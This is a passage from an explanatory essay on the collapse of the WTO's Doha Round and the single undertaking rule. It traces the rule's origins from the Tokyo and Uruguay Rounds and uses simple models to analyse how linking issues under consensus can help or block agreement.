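# The collapse of the WTO's Doha Round and the single undertaking

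## The WTO, its negotiating rounds and the road from Doha to July 2008

The Doha Round was a set of world trade negotiations that the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001 and planned to finish by the start of 2005. The agenda included farm subsidies, industrial tariffs, services, patents and customs paperwork. Almost all of it fell under the single undertaking, the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. In July 2008 ministers in Geneva came close to an outline deal on farm and industrial trade, but broke off talks over a safeguard that would have let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged or prices fell. The members later gave up the package and negotiated some of its parts separately. People still disagree about how much of the failure the rule explains.

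### The WTO and its way of deciding

The WTO began work on 1 January 1995 as the successor to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that 23 countries had drawn up in 1947 to undo some of the protectionism of the 1930s. In its introductory booklet, the WTO (2003) describes itself as a negotiating forum above all. Its members also use it to administer their existing agreements, settle disputes about them and monitor one another's trade policies. In August 2008 it had a staff of about 625 and 152 members, which together accounted for over 95% of world trade (Fergusson, 2008).

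The WTO's members, rather than its staff, make its decisions. They do so through the Ministerial Conference, a meeting of trade ministers from every member that must be held at least once every two years, and between those meetings through the General Council, where each member has a representative. The director-general, who from 2005 was Pascal Lamy of France, can call meetings and propose compromises but cannot adopt them.

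WTO members decide by consensus. Under a footnote to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, signed in 1994, a body has reached consensus when no member present at the meeting formally objects. A government can therefore let a proposal it dislikes pass by staying silent, and any member present can block a decision by formally objecting. The treaty also allows a vote when consensus fails, with one vote per member and, as a rule, a simple majority, but in practice members do not use this option.

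*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that consensus favours the status quo and that members differ in their ability to keep up a veto. Every member can block a decision, but a small country that depends on a large one for aid or market access will think hard before it objects alone.

The WTO's 150 delegations cannot bargain in full session. The WTO acknowledges that breakthroughs rarely come in formal meetings and instead come in smaller ones. The best known of these is the "Green Room", a gathering of 20 to 40 delegations named after the director-general's conference room. Coalitions send their coordinators, who speak for absent members and report back to them. Ismail (2009), who headed South Africa's delegation, explains in *An assessment of the WTO Doha Round July–December 2008 collapse* that such gatherings have no legal standing. Whatever a small group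 settles still has to go to the whole membership, so a deal needs the active agreement of a few governments and then no objection from any of the others.

### Rounds, tariffs and modalities

A round is a multi-year negotiation among all members on many trade subjects at once. GATT members held eight of them between 1947 and 1994. The first five dealt only with tariffs and had at most 38 participants each. The Kennedy Round of 1964–67 had 62 participants, and the Tokyo Round of 1973–79 had 102 and also addressed barriers other than tariffs. The Uruguay Round (1986–94) had 123 participants by its end. It lasted seven and a half years, almost twice as long as planned, and covered services, intellectual property, textiles, agriculture and the creation of the WTO.

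The method worked for cutting industrial tariffs. *Understanding import tariffs under WTO law* (Grieger, 2025) puts the average reduction at between 33% and 38% in each of the last three rounds. But the method also left the more difficult sectors for later. Agriculture would cause most of the trouble, although *The Doha Development Agenda* (Fergusson, Cooper et al., 2005) puts it at only 7.6% of world trade in 2002, compared with 20.5% for services and 71.9% for industrial goods.

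In tariff talks, WTO members bargain over bound tariffs, the legal maximum duties they promise not to exceed. The duties they actually charge, called applied tariffs, can be much lower. According to Grieger, India's bound tariffs on farm goods averaged 113.1% in 2022, while its applied tariffs averaged 39.6%. On a $100 shipment at those average rates, Indian customs would collect $39.60 but could legally collect up to $113.10. If India cut the bound rate by a third, the maximum would drop to $75.40 and the importer would still pay $39.60. The European Union's averages for farm goods were 12.2% and 11.4%, so most of a one-third cut there would reduce the duty actually charged.

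Much of the quarrelling in the Doha Round stems from this gap. An exporter sees little gain in a cut that leaves the bound rate above the applied rate, while the importing government sees itself giving up a right it might one day need. A member that wants to exceed a bound rate must normally renegotiate with its trading partners and may have to compensate them. Exceptions include safeguards, which are temporary duties against a surge of imports. The dispute of July 2008 was about a new safeguard.

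Tariff promises also extend to every member, because the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule requires each member to treat all the others as well as it treats the best-treated one. If the EU lowers its ordinary beef tariff to please Brazil, Australia gets the lower rate too, whether or not it has offered anything in return. Negotiators therefore like to bargain with all the big exporters of a product at once. The main way around the rule is a free trade agreement, whose parties may favour one another if the agreement covers substantially all trade between them. Such agreements gave members an alternative to WTO negotiations. By Fergusson's count, governments had notified 385 regional agreements by November 2007, and 197 of them were in force.

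With so many members and thousands of products, nobody negotiates each tariff from scratch. Members first settle modalities, the formulas and exceptions from which each of them then calculates its exact commitments. Ismail distinguishes these from a framework, which fixes the architecture but leaves the numbers open. In the talks on industrial goods, which go by the name of non-agricultural market access (NAMA), the negotiators worked with the "Swiss formula":

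new tariff = (A × old tariff) / (A + old tariff)

The coefficient A is also the upper limit on tariffs after the cut. With A at 20, a tariff of 30% falls to 12% and one of 60% falls to 15%, so the highest tariffs are cut most. Disputes over modalities are therefore largely about A and how many products members may exempt from the formula. Members write out their schedules, product by product, only after they have agreed on both. When ministers met in July 2008, seven years after the launch, they were still working on modalities.

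### Why ministers launched a round in 2001

Ministers had tried to start a round two years earlier, in Seattle, and failed badly. Rockwell (2024), in *Seattle Debacle Presaged the End of the Road for Open Trade*, recalls that problems in the system were visible before the delegates arrived. Street protests made the meeting famous, but there was also trouble inside the hall. Developing countries, which had left most decisions under GATT to rich countries, pressed their own demands much harder than before.

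Negotiations on agriculture and services still began in early 2000, because members had committed to them at the end of the Uruguay Round. The United States and some others wanted a wider agenda, so that governments that made concessions on agriculture could gain in other areas. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came two months before the next conference. Fergusson reports that some officials saw a new round as a show of political cohesion, and some hoped it would help a weak world economy. World output grew more slowly in 2001 than in any year for two decades, and world trade shrank.

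Developing countries still had to agree, or at least not object, and many of them thought the Uruguay Round had been lopsided. They had taken on most of the obligations of rich countries, including new rules on intellectual property, and had raised the share of their tariff lines under legal ceilings from 21% to 73%. Rich countries meanwhile kept subsidising farmers whose surpluses undercut producers elsewhere. According to the WTO, members raised around 100 complaints about implementing the Uruguay agreements in the run-up to the Doha conference, and had settled more than 40 of them by the time it ended. Ismail cites the economist Michael Finger, who was still writing in 2007 of a "hangover from the Uruguay Round".

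The round's official name is the Doha Development Agenda. In the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration* (2001), ministers undertook to put developing countries' "needs and interests at the heart of the Work Programme". They also promised these countries "less than full reciprocity" in industrial tariff cuts, meaning smaller cuts than those of rich countries. Fergusson, Cooper and colleagues argue that the emphasis on development was partly a way to get the majority of members to agree to a round at all. Nobody specified how much smaller the cuts could be, so rich and developing countries could later accuse each other of betraying the mandate.

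Four subjects had an especially insecure place on the agenda: investment, competition policy, transparency in government procurement, and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures). Members call them the Singapore issues, after the 1996 conference that set up working groups on them. The EU wanted agreements on all four but many developing countries wanted none, so ministers at Doha postponed the start of negotiations to the next conference and made it depend on a decision there "by explicit consensus". Moon (2003), in *From Seattle to Doha*, judged that Doha had largely deferred finding a focused agenda.

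### Who wanted what

The declaration set three aims for farm trade: lower tariffs, an end to export subsidies, and large cuts in "trade-distorting domestic support", meaning payments that encourage farmers to produce more than they otherwise would. The United States was keenest on the first two. Above all, it wanted developing countries to open their markets to food, manufactures and services. It accepted that its own farm subsidies would have to fall but hoped to keep the income programmes Congress had enacted in 2002. It also defended its laws against dumped and subsidised imports.

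The European Union was more exposed on tariffs. In June 2003 its farm ministers agreed to separate part of their payments to farmers from production, which made subsidy cuts easier to offer but did little to open the European market. Like Japan, the EU wanted room to cut some farm tariffs less than others. It also wanted better access to foreign markets for its industrial goods and legal protection for regional names such as Bordeaux.

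Brazil and India led the opposition to both through the G20 of developing countries, which they formed in 2003 with China, South Africa and others. This group is unrelated to the G20 of large economies whose leaders hold summits. It demanded deep cuts in American and European subsidies. Brazil and India were not natural partners, because Brazil is a major farm exporter and India had a very large number of small farmers to protect. Brazil also belonged to the Cairns Group, an alliance of exporters, including Australia and Canada, that wanted lower farm tariffs nearly everywhere. Ministers had approved China's entry into the WTO at Doha, but for most of the round China left the leadership of the G20 to Brazil and India.

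India pursued its defensive interests through the G33, a coalition of about 46 developing countries that Indonesia coordinated. According to the Asian Farmers' Association's *The “G-Guide” Groupings in the WTO Agriculture Negotiations*, the G33 wanted each developing country to choose its own "special products" to shelter from tariff cuts, and it wanted a safeguard open to all developing countries for all farm products. Another group, the NAMA-11, resisted deep cuts in developing countries' tariffs on industrial goods. Ismail compares its role to that of the G20 in agriculture.

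The African Group, which Patel (2007) dates to 1997, had less to offer in a tariff bargain and had different concerns. Several of its members wanted an end to the cotton subsidies that depressed the price their growers could get. The poorest countries, many of them African, wanted to keep their preferential access to rich markets, which lost value each time the EU or the United States cut tariffs for all WTO members under the MFN rule.

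These memberships overlapped, even between coalitions with conflicting aims. Indonesia belonged to the Cairns Group, which wanted to open farm markets, and to the G33, which wanted to shield them, as well as to the NAMA-11. Coalitions made consensus more manageable because one coordinator could speak for dozens of governments, but they also meant that one country's objection could become the objection of forty.

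### From Cancún to the eve of the Geneva meeting

The negotiators missed their first big deadline, 31 March 2003, for farm modalities, and missed the deadline for industrial goods two months later. By the time ministers met in Cancún, Mexico, that September, they were seeking a framework instead of modalities, but they failed to agree on that too. The United States and the EU had made a joint farm proposal, which the G20 had formed to oppose. The conference broke up over the Singapore issues before ministers had formally discussed agriculture. Fergusson lists other causes, including delegations that merely restated their demands and a chairman, the Mexican foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, who in some critics' view ended the meeting too soon. Because the farm gap was wide and ministers had hardly tested whether they could close it, the talks might have broken down over the next item even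 if ministers had compromised on the Singapore issues.

The talks recovered in less than a year. In January 2004 the US Trade Representative, Robert Zoellick, wrote to the other ministers urging them not to lose the year, and suggested that investment and competition could be dropped from the agenda. The EU accepted an end date for export subsidies and gave up three of its four Singapore issues, while developing countries agreed to negotiate on the fourth, trade facilitation. The General Council adopted the resulting framework, the WTO's *Doha Work Programme* (2004), on 1 August. Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the rich countries' agenda, welcomed the removal of the three issues but noted that they were excluded only for the duration of the round.

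Members had treated the agenda as one package under the single undertaking, yet when part of it proved impossible in 2004, they took that part out and carried on. This worked because the part's main sponsor could do without it, whereas agriculture was the reason Brazil, the United States and many others were negotiating, so no one could remove it in the same way.

The framework contained principles but few numbers. Countries with higher farm subsidies would cut them by more. The framework accepted special products and a safeguard for developing countries but did not define how either would work. At the Hong Kong conference in December 2005, ministers added a 2013 end date for export subsidies and some market access for the poorest members. They set a deadline of 30 April 2006 for agreeing on modalities, but missed that one too.

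By then the central bargain had three parts, and in June 2006 Lamy proposed figures for each. Under what reporters called the "20-20-20" proposal, the United States would keep its farm subsidies below $20 billion, rich countries would cut farm tariffs by at least 54% on average, and developing countries would cap industrial tariffs at 20%. All sides criticised the proposal. On 23 July ministers from the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, Brazil and India failed to break the deadlock, and the next day Lamy suspended the round. The EU blamed the Americans for offering no further subsidy cuts. The Americans replied that neither the EU nor the G20 had offered enough market access to justify further cuts.

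Talks resumed fully in January 2007. The United States, the EU, Brazil and India then met in Potsdam, Germany, but their talks broke down on 21 June over much the same exchange as before. Developing countries wanted deeper cuts in rich countries' farm subsidies, and rich countries wanted deeper cuts in developing countries' industrial tariffs. Six governments in 2006, and then four in 2007, could not agree among themselves, so the wider membership, including its small members, never had a text to accept or block.

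The US president's trade promotion authority expired ten days after Potsdam. It had required Congress to approve or reject trade agreements without amending them, so other governments now had reason to fear that Congress would reopen whatever they signed. But the talks continued, and in July 2007 the chairmen of the farm and industrial negotiations issued draft modalities, their own estimates of where a balance might lie. They revised the drafts in February, May and July 2008. Nearly everyone found fault with them. Ismail, whose delegation spoke for the NAMA-11, objected that the chairman of the industrial talks had set the level of ambition himself. But the drafts gave ministers a common text with a limited range of figures to choose from, which they had lacked in Potsdam.

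Lamy called ministers to Geneva for 21 July 2008. The day before, the G20 met there with the coordinators of the G33, the NAMA-11, the African Group and several other alliances. In the *Developing-country groups joint statement* (2008), they promised to contribute to a result and called on developed countries to show from the outset that they were ready to deliver a development round.

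## What the single undertaking required, and where it came from

Even if ministers had agreed on farm and industrial trade in July 2008, no tariff would have changed, because members still had to finish services, the rules on dumping and subsidies, and the rest of the agenda. This requirement came from paragraph 47 of the declaration ministers had adopted in Doha.

### Paragraph 47

The paragraph has three sentences, and its full text is in the WTO's *Doha Declarations* (2003). In the first sentence, members agreed to treat "the conduct, conclusion and entry into force" of the results "as parts of a single undertaking". *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (Wolfe, 2008) explains what each of these three terms meant. Wolfe, a political scientist, interviewed more than 50 officials and ambassadors in Geneva during the round.

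"Conduct" meant all subjects moved forward in parallel, each in its own negotiating group, whose chairman drafted the texts. In 2002 the EU insisted on "strict symmetry in the timelines" for industrial tariffs, services and agriculture, so that it could weigh what it gained in one against what it gave up in another. Parallel talks were hard on small delegations. The round had seven negotiating groups, and members adopted a guideline that, as far as possible, only one should meet at a time.

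"Conclusion" meant that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed and, Wolfe adds, until everybody had agreed, so every offer was provisional. A government could accept a formula for industrial tariffs in March and withdraw its acceptance in July if the offers on farm subsidies disappointed it. Under paragraph 45, ministers would hold a special session to adopt the results only once they had them "in all areas".

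"Entry into force" meant that new rules would bind no member until they bound all of them. This protected a government from having to cut its tariffs while a major trading partner's parliament was still debating ratification. It was also the least worked out of the three terms. According to Wolfe, seven years into the round members had not considered how to bring so large a package into force, and it was hard to imagine them doing so all at once.

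The rule rested on a ministerial declaration, which members could reinterpret or amend by consensus, as they did in 2004 when they dropped three of the Singapore issues. *Single Undertaking* (Patel 2003), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, concluded that the rule was not a binding norm. But governments treated it as binding. When Lamy told an informal meeting in early 2008 that the single undertaking was still the fundamental principle of the negotiation, nobody questioned it. Wolfe found nothing directly comparable in any other international organisation. The closest analogy was the single negotiating text that governments used to conclude the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea.

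### The exceptions, and why members rarely used them

Paragraph 47 begins with an exception for the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the treaty under which WTO panels rule on complaints between members. Members aimed to agree on improvements to it by May 2003 and bring them into force as soon as possible afterwards, whatever happened to the rest of the round. The lawyer Lorand Bartels explains in *Sequencing the Implementation of Obligations in WTO Negotiations* (Commonwealth Trade Hot Topics, 2014) that members thought better dispute settlement would benefit all of them equally, so no member needed a concession in another area in return.

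They missed the deadline anyway and still had no agreement in July 2008. This subject was outside the package, and members supposedly shared the gains from it, but it moved no faster than the subjects inside. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to blame the package for every delay.

The second sentence of paragraph 47 contains a wider exception, which let members apply agreements "reached at an early stage" before the round ended, on either a provisional or a definitive basis. Bartels argues that a provisional agreement is probably not binding, and members cannot enforce it through dispute settlement because panels may hear complaints only under a fixed list of treaties. A definitive agreement most likely has ordinary legal force, so it is an alternative to the single undertaking for the subject it covers. Bartels adds that the clause was originally a concession to developing countries.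 Paragraph 12 supports this reading, since it applies the clause to those countries' complaints about implementing the Uruguay Round agreements, but paragraph 47 contains no such limit.

This looked generous on paper, but each early agreement still needed consensus, so a government that wanted to keep a popular subject as a bargaining counter could object. Members had also ruled out an early agreement on agriculture, the most important subject. Under paragraph 14, the farm talks had to finish "at the date of conclusion of the negotiating agenda as a whole". If a farm exporter such as Brazil had let other subjects go ahead in 2004, it would have had less to withhold when the bargaining over agriculture became serious.

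The paragraph's third sentence was supposed to address this problem by having members take early agreements "into account in assessing the overall balance" of the round. Bartels doubts that they could have done so. For example, a country that accepted costly customs reforms in 2004 might ask for credit in 2008, when its partners want it to cut farm tariffs by 36%. It would have to show how much larger a cut they would otherwise have demanded. Its partners could reply that 36% already includes the credit, and nobody could check, because the bargain without the earlier reform never took place. Bartels therefore advises developing countries to sign an early agreement only if it is balanced in itself. But such an agreement hardly needs a package, so the exit worked best for the subjects that least needed it. By 2014 members had expressly invoked the clause only once, for a 2006 decision on the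 transparency of regional trade agreements.

### From the Tokyo codes to Punta del Este

Trade negotiators had handled several subjects side by side since the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, but they first put a version of the single undertaking into words in GATT's *Tokyo Declaration* (1973), which opened the next round. Ministers agreed to consider the negotiations "one undertaking, the various elements of which shall move forward together". This applied only to the conduct of the talks. When the Tokyo Round ended in 1979, governments had agreed on tariff cuts and separate codes on matters such as subsidies, dumping, customs valuation, import licensing and government procurement, and each government chose which codes to sign.

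Patel reports that some countries, mainly developed ones, signed all the codes, while others signed one or two and many signed none. Developing countries complained that the major traders had negotiated the texts among themselves and presented them to everyone else as final. They also found little in the codes that addressed their concerns. The subsidies code, for instance, put hardly any limits on farm subsidies.

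The other side, above all in the United States, complained about free riders, countries that enjoyed the system's benefits under the MFN rule without taking on its obligations. Patel thinks this complaint was exaggerated and cites a 1979 study by Finger of the two rounds before Tokyo, which found that as much as 90% of the American imports on which the United States had made concessions came from countries that had made concessions in return. This is good evidence about tariffs, where negotiators can choose products based on which countries export them, but weaker evidence about the codes, because a government that reforms its customs valuation will find it harder to direct the benefit to particular countries.

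The phrase "single undertaking" first appears in GATT's *Punta del Este Declaration* (1986), which ministers adopted to open the Uruguay Round. They applied it to "the launching, the conduct and the implementation of the outcome" and included a clause on early agreements almost identical to the one later used in the Doha Declaration.

There are several accounts of why the single undertaking was adopted. According to Patel, the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, proposed the rule to protect its farm policy. If all subjects had to be agreed together, it could demand something in return for any concession on agriculture, or stall the whole round. Latin American farm exporters supported the rule for the opposite reason, since it would prevent the major powers from leaving agriculture out again. In its *Trade and Development Report 1994*, the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development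 similarly described the rule as a way to end the neglect of agriculture and textiles. Wolfe records another account, in which the rule's sponsors wanted to defeat a demand by Brazil, India and others to keep services out of the GATT negotiations.

The text of the declaration counts against that last version. Ministers placed the single undertaking in Part I, on trade in goods, and dealt with services in a separate Part II. The journalist Raghavan (1986), in *Politically Single, Legally Separate MTNs in Goods and Services*, reported from Punta del Este that ministers adopted the two parts separately and then the declaration as a whole, a compromise that let both the Americans and their opponents claim victory. In February 1987 the Indian ambassador said that India understood the round as a single political undertaking, with a common start and end. But as Patel explains this reading, nobody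 expected every result to bind every country, or governments to trade concessions on goods for concessions on services.

### Closing the Uruguay Round

Over about four years, the meaning of the single undertaking changed, and by the end of the round it required every country to accept every result.

Ministers had planned to finish the Uruguay Round in Brussels in December 1990. Latin American farm exporters rejected compromises that came mainly from the industrial countries, because these offered too little on agriculture. Patel calls this arguably the first practical use of the link between subjects. According to one account that Wolfe collects, American negotiators began to worry around the same time about ending up with another set of optional codes. The first proposals for a new trade organisation, which nobody had foreseen at Punta del Este, also date from 1990.

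In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the director-general of GATT, issued a complete draft of the results. He stated that nothing was agreed until the whole package was agreed, and that governments could change the draft only by consensus. Until then a country could keep a proposal out of the text by objecting to it, but now the proposal was already in the text, and any other country could keep it there by objecting to its removal. Over the next two years, according to Patel, the only changes were those the major industrial countries had agreed among themselves.

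Negotiators had substantially finished the round by 15 December 1993, as ministers noted in the *Marrakesh Declaration of 15 April 1994*. In the Final Act, the 124 participating governments and the European Communities made the agreement establishing the WTO "open for acceptance as a whole". Nearly all the other agreements were annexes to it, and governments could not enter reservations. A developing country that wanted the agreement on textiles therefore also had to accept the one on patents.

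A country already in GATT could still have refused the whole package, because GATT's MFN rule covered its exports to the two largest markets, the United States and the European Community. Those two removed this option by changing treaties. The WTO package included GATT 1994, which repeated the old GATT almost word for word but was formally distinct from it. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO, including GATT 1994, and withdrew from the GATT of 1947. They then had no obligations under the old treaty to a country that stayed behind. *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (Steinberg 2002) describes this tactic from the point of view of a participant in the negotiations.

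Under the old arrangement, a clothing-exporting country that objected to the patent agreement could have declined to sign it, and its shirts would still have entered the United States at the MFN rate. After the American withdrawal, the United States could legally have charged any duty on those shirts. The country therefore had to accept the whole package or lose its treaty rights in its most important markets.

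Nobody voted, and nobody formally objected. Steinberg argues that this is typical. Governments have opened trade rounds by bargaining under the rules, which gives each side something, but have closed them by bargaining from power, which may leave some countries worse off than before. Steinberg calls this kind of consensus decision-making "organized hypocrisy." Developing countries were also offered something for signing. Wolfe points out that they accepted rules on investment and intellectual property in return for new obligations on industrial countries in textiles and tropical products. Because countries faced the offer and the threat at the same time, it is impossible to tell how many would have signed for the offer alone.

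### Why Doha had no such threat

Between 1995 and 2001, WTO members negotiated subject by subject, and in 1998 President Clinton asked whether they could lower trade barriers without "waiting for every issue in every sector to be resolved". But the EU wanted something in exchange for concessions on agriculture, and developing countries wanted to keep their complaints about the last round on the agenda. Ministers therefore adopted the single undertaking again for the next round, in its strictest wording so far.

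| Declaration | What ministers tied together | Early agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 1973 | Elements that "shall move forward together" | No provision | Tariff cuts and optional codes |
| Punta del Este, 1986 | "the launching, the conduct and the implementation of the outcome" | Allowed | Nearly all agreements bind all members |
| Doha, 2001 | "the conduct, conclusion and entry into force of the outcome" | Allowed; dispute settlement outside the package | No package |

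The Doha wording is tighter than that of Punta del Este in other ways too. It applies to services as well as goods, and it omits the ministers' 1986 agreement to seek balanced concessions within broad areas to avoid "unwarranted cross-sectoral demands". Yet only the looser 1986 wording led to a package that covered nearly everything. What governments stood to lose by refusing the package explains this difference much better than the wording does.

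A country that refused the deal in 1994 would have lost its rights in its main markets, but a member that refused in 2008 gave up only what the new deal would have brought. The existing WTO agreements stayed in force, so its exports still received MFN treatment and it could still bring complaints before a panel.

To repeat the earlier tactic, the United States and the EU would have had to leave the WTO together and set up a successor. They would have given up their rights under the services and patent rules they had fought for in the Uruguay Round, along with their guaranteed access to the Chinese, Indian and Brazilian markets. They would also have needed a common position on agriculture, but they had blamed each other for the 2006 breakdown.

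The WTO's founding agreement contains a similar provision. Under Article X, a three-quarters majority of members may decide that an amendment is so important that a member that rejects it can stay only with the consent of the Ministerial Conference. Members have never used this power. They generally avoid votes, and a vote on expelling a country as large as India or the United States would have been an odd way to start.

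### Package, consensus and uniform obligations

The single undertaking and the consensus rule have separate origins, but the Doha Round had both, so it is easy to blame the single undertaking for effects of the consensus rule. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* notes that the GATT of 1947 provided only for voting and did not contain the word "consensus", which developed through practice. Consensus was well established before the single undertaking existed. *Majority Decisions Don't Help Trade Negotiations* (Raghavan 1986) reports that two weeks before ministers adopted the Punta del Este declaration, Dunkel told reporters that the ministers would take no majority decisions there, because such decisions "do not help in trade policy matters".

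A package rule can exist without a consensus rule, and vice versa. A parliament, for example, can pass a large budget bill as a package by majority vote. The WTO operates by consensus, but its talks on telecommunications and financial services, which ended in 1997, were not part of any package.

Under consensus, each member has a veto, and combining subjects into a package extends that veto to all of them. Suppose that members are negotiating ten subjects and one member objects to one of them. If they decide each subject separately by consensus, they can still adopt the other nine. If they vote on the ten as a package, they can adopt all of them despite the objection. If the package requires consensus, the objection blocks all ten. Bartels regards this as the main drawback of the single undertaking, to be weighed against the wider range of trades it makes possible. Wolfe sees an advantage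 for small members, because the others cannot easily ignore a member whose objection can hold up everything.

"Single undertaking" also refers to the uniformity of WTO law, a feature of the Uruguay Round's outcome rather than a way of negotiating. Pauwelyn (2005), in *The Transformation of World Trade*, counts more than thirty WTO agreements, all but two of which bind every member. Economists disagreed about whether this uniformity was good. Patel quotes Jagdish Bhagwati, who in 1998 called a single set of rules for world trade a considerable achievement, and Gerald Helleiner, who argued in 2000 that such a varied membership needed more freedom to join or leave particular agreements.

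Although all members had to accept the same package, their obligations differed greatly in practice because developing countries had obtained longer deadlines and various exemptions. Wolfe says governments carry out their obligations in "wildly inconsistent" ways. The Doha declaration also promised developing countries special treatment in every part of the farm negotiations.

Exemptions therefore became one of the main subjects of bargaining. Under the Tokyo codes, a government could decline to sign a code it disliked. Under the single undertaking it could not opt out, so it had to get its exception into the text before the round closed, without any other member objecting. Wolfe observes that the single undertaking thus limited special treatment for developing countries while greatly increasing their demands for it. The G33's special products were one such exception, as was the safeguard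 over which ministers broke off their talks in Geneva.

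## When bundling issues helps agreement and when it blocks it

A government that would lose from cutting its farm tariffs may still agree to cut them if the same deal opens foreign markets to its manufacturers. Making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another is usually called issue linkage, and the single undertaking applied it to nearly everything on the Doha agenda. In theory, such a package can succeed where separate talks would fail, but it can also block agreements that would have passed on their own.

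### Linkage as exchange

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979), Tollison and Willett observed that most well-publicised proposals for linkage seemed to come from governments trying to extend their bargaining power, or their veto, from one subject to others. They added another motive, based on the economic theory of exchange. Two governments that want concessions on different subjects can both gain by trading them.

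Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, relates issue linkage to Ronald Coase's idea that parties who can bargain freely will find an efficient deal whatever legal rights they start with. Taken literally, this idea implies one negotiation covering everything. Conconi gives two reasons why this does not happen. Governments rarely pay each other in cash, so they have to find concessions that the other side wants. Bargaining also becomes harder with each added subject or party, which may be why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the pioneers of linkage theory also stressed this difficulty.

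The order of negotiations can also matter. Conconi describes a model by Copeland in which countries negotiate over trade and global pollution. Countries that export goods made by polluting industries want to settle free trade first, because it commits them to producing more of those goods and so strengthens their bargaining position in the pollution talks. Countries that import these goods want to negotiate both issues together. The EU's demand for matching timetables in the Doha Round followed similar reasoning, since a government can't exchange a concession it has already made for one in return.

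Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the agenda as something negotiators choose. Adding a subject can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but it can also shrink or destroy that zone. In a passage that Wolfe quotes, Sebenius lists the additions that help: unrelated subjects that the parties value differently, items that compensate a loser, and subjects that are worth more together than apart.

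Trade history offers some support for the exchange argument. According to Wolfe, the separate negotiations on agriculture and services that began in 2000 made no progress. During the Uruguay Round, business associations in Europe and Japan lobbied for the whole package, including its farm reforms, because services and intellectual property were on the agenda. Linkage can therefore change the balance of interests within a country as well as between countries. But as late as 2012, Poast wrote in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* that, apart from a few case studies, nobody had shown directly that linkage makes agreement more likely, and examined European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 to find out whether it does.

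### Three countries and three subjects

Suppose three countries decide by consensus. X exports food, Y exports manufactures, and Z is a small country that exports little of either and has a few factories to protect. The numbers below are each country's gain or loss compared with no agreement, and each country judges a package by the sum of its own gains and losses.

| Proposal | X | Y | Z | Result |
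|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm tariffs | +5 | −2 | 0 | Y blocks |
| Industrial tariffs | −2 | +5 | −2 | X and Z block |
| Customs reform | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes |
| Farm and industrial tariffs | +3 | +3 | −2 | Z blocks |
| All three | +4 | +4 | −1 | Z blocks |
| All three, with Z exempt from industrial cuts | +4 | +4 | +1 | Passes |

If the countries decide each subject separately, only customs reform passes. Combining farm and industrial tariff cuts lets X and Y agree, because each gives up 2 to gain 5 (the exchange effect). But Z gains nothing from the farm cuts and loses 2 from the industrial ones, so it objects.

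Adding customs reform raises Z's total only to −1, so Z still objects, and all three countries lose a customs reform they wanted. Customs has become a hostage issue, meaning that members agree on it but cannot adopt it until they settle something else. If customs reform were worth 3 to Z instead of 1, Z would accept the package. Adding a popular subject therefore secures agreement only if the reluctant members value it more than they dislike the rest.

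Exempting Z from the industrial cuts rescues the deal if Z's market is so small that Y loses little. WTO negotiators used such exemptions. Wolfe reports that under the early 2008 draft on industrial goods, the least developed countries would not have had to cut any tariffs, and some other developing countries would have done little more than bring their bound tariffs closer to their applied ones. All of these countries would still have had to let the others go ahead. Exempting a market the size of China's would have removed much of Y's reason to sign.

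Z can also ask for more than it needs. X and Y together gain 8 from the package without the exemption, and they would lose all of it if Z objected. Compensation of 1 would cover Z's loss, but X and Y would still be better off giving Z 7 than losing the deal. Demanding a share of other members' gains in return for not using a veto is called hold-out. Even an exempted Z, which gains 1 from the package, could try it, but its threat would be less credible because it would lose that gain by vetoing the deal.

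The all-or-nothing rule affects how much Z must be paid to consent. Suppose the countries would adopt customs reform even if the larger package failed. Z would still gain 1 without the package, so it would need a payment of at least 2 to accept it. X and Y would still gain 2 between them, so they would pay at most 6. When customs reform depends on the package, Z needs only 1, but X and Y would pay up to 8. Tying in customs reform may therefore let X and Y pay Z less, but it also lets Z demand more from them. This strategy suits large members and coalitions better, since small countries seldom dare to object alone.

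### When linkage is compulsory

In Tollison and Willett's argument, governments choose whether to link subjects, but WTO members had to link them. Conconi and Perroni (2002) study this difference in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*. They use "tie-in" for a rule that agreements must cover several subjects, and ask whether such a rule makes a deal among all countries on all subjects more stable.

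The model has three identical countries that trade with one another and share the same pollution. A country can cooperate on trade with one partner and on the environment with another, unless the two issues are linked, in which case any countries that cooperate must do so on both. A deal is stable if no country or pair of countries can gain by leaving it once the others have responded.

In one numerical case with three countries, trade is important and full cooperation gives each country a payoff of 0.722. Without a tie-in between the trade and environmental agreements, one country could leave only the environmental agreement and still benefit from the other two countries' pollution cuts. Its payoff would rise to 0.742, while the others would get 0.697 each and could not do better by retaliating. Under a tie-in, the country would have to leave the trade agreement too and would get only 0.642,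 so the tie-in keeps it in both agreements.

In another case, trade matters much less and the tie-in has the opposite effect. Full cooperation gives each country 0.907, but under the tie-in a country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923, because the other two prefer to go on limiting pollution. Without the tie-in, the other two would drop their environmental agreement and keep the one on trade. This would raise their own payoffs slightly and leave the deserter with 0.859, so no country would desert. The tie-in removes this deterrent by forbidding a trade-only agreement.

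Conconi and Perroni then tried 190 combinations of two of the model's parameters. The tie-in changed the stability of the full deal in 37% of them, helping in roughly 63 combinations and hurting in roughly 7. But the result depends on how countries divide the gains. With a different bargaining rule, the tie-in made no difference in either of the two cases above.

The paper also mentions a stricter rule, under which the only agreement allowed is one among all countries on all issues. If the countries are identical, this rule always produces the full deal, because each country gains from it and has no other agreement to turn to. This version is the closest to the single undertaking, but its support for the rule depends on the countries being identical. A country in Z's position would prefer no agreement to the full deal. WTO members also did not face a choice between a full deal and no cooperation,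 since they would keep their existing agreements either way.

### Many subjects and many members

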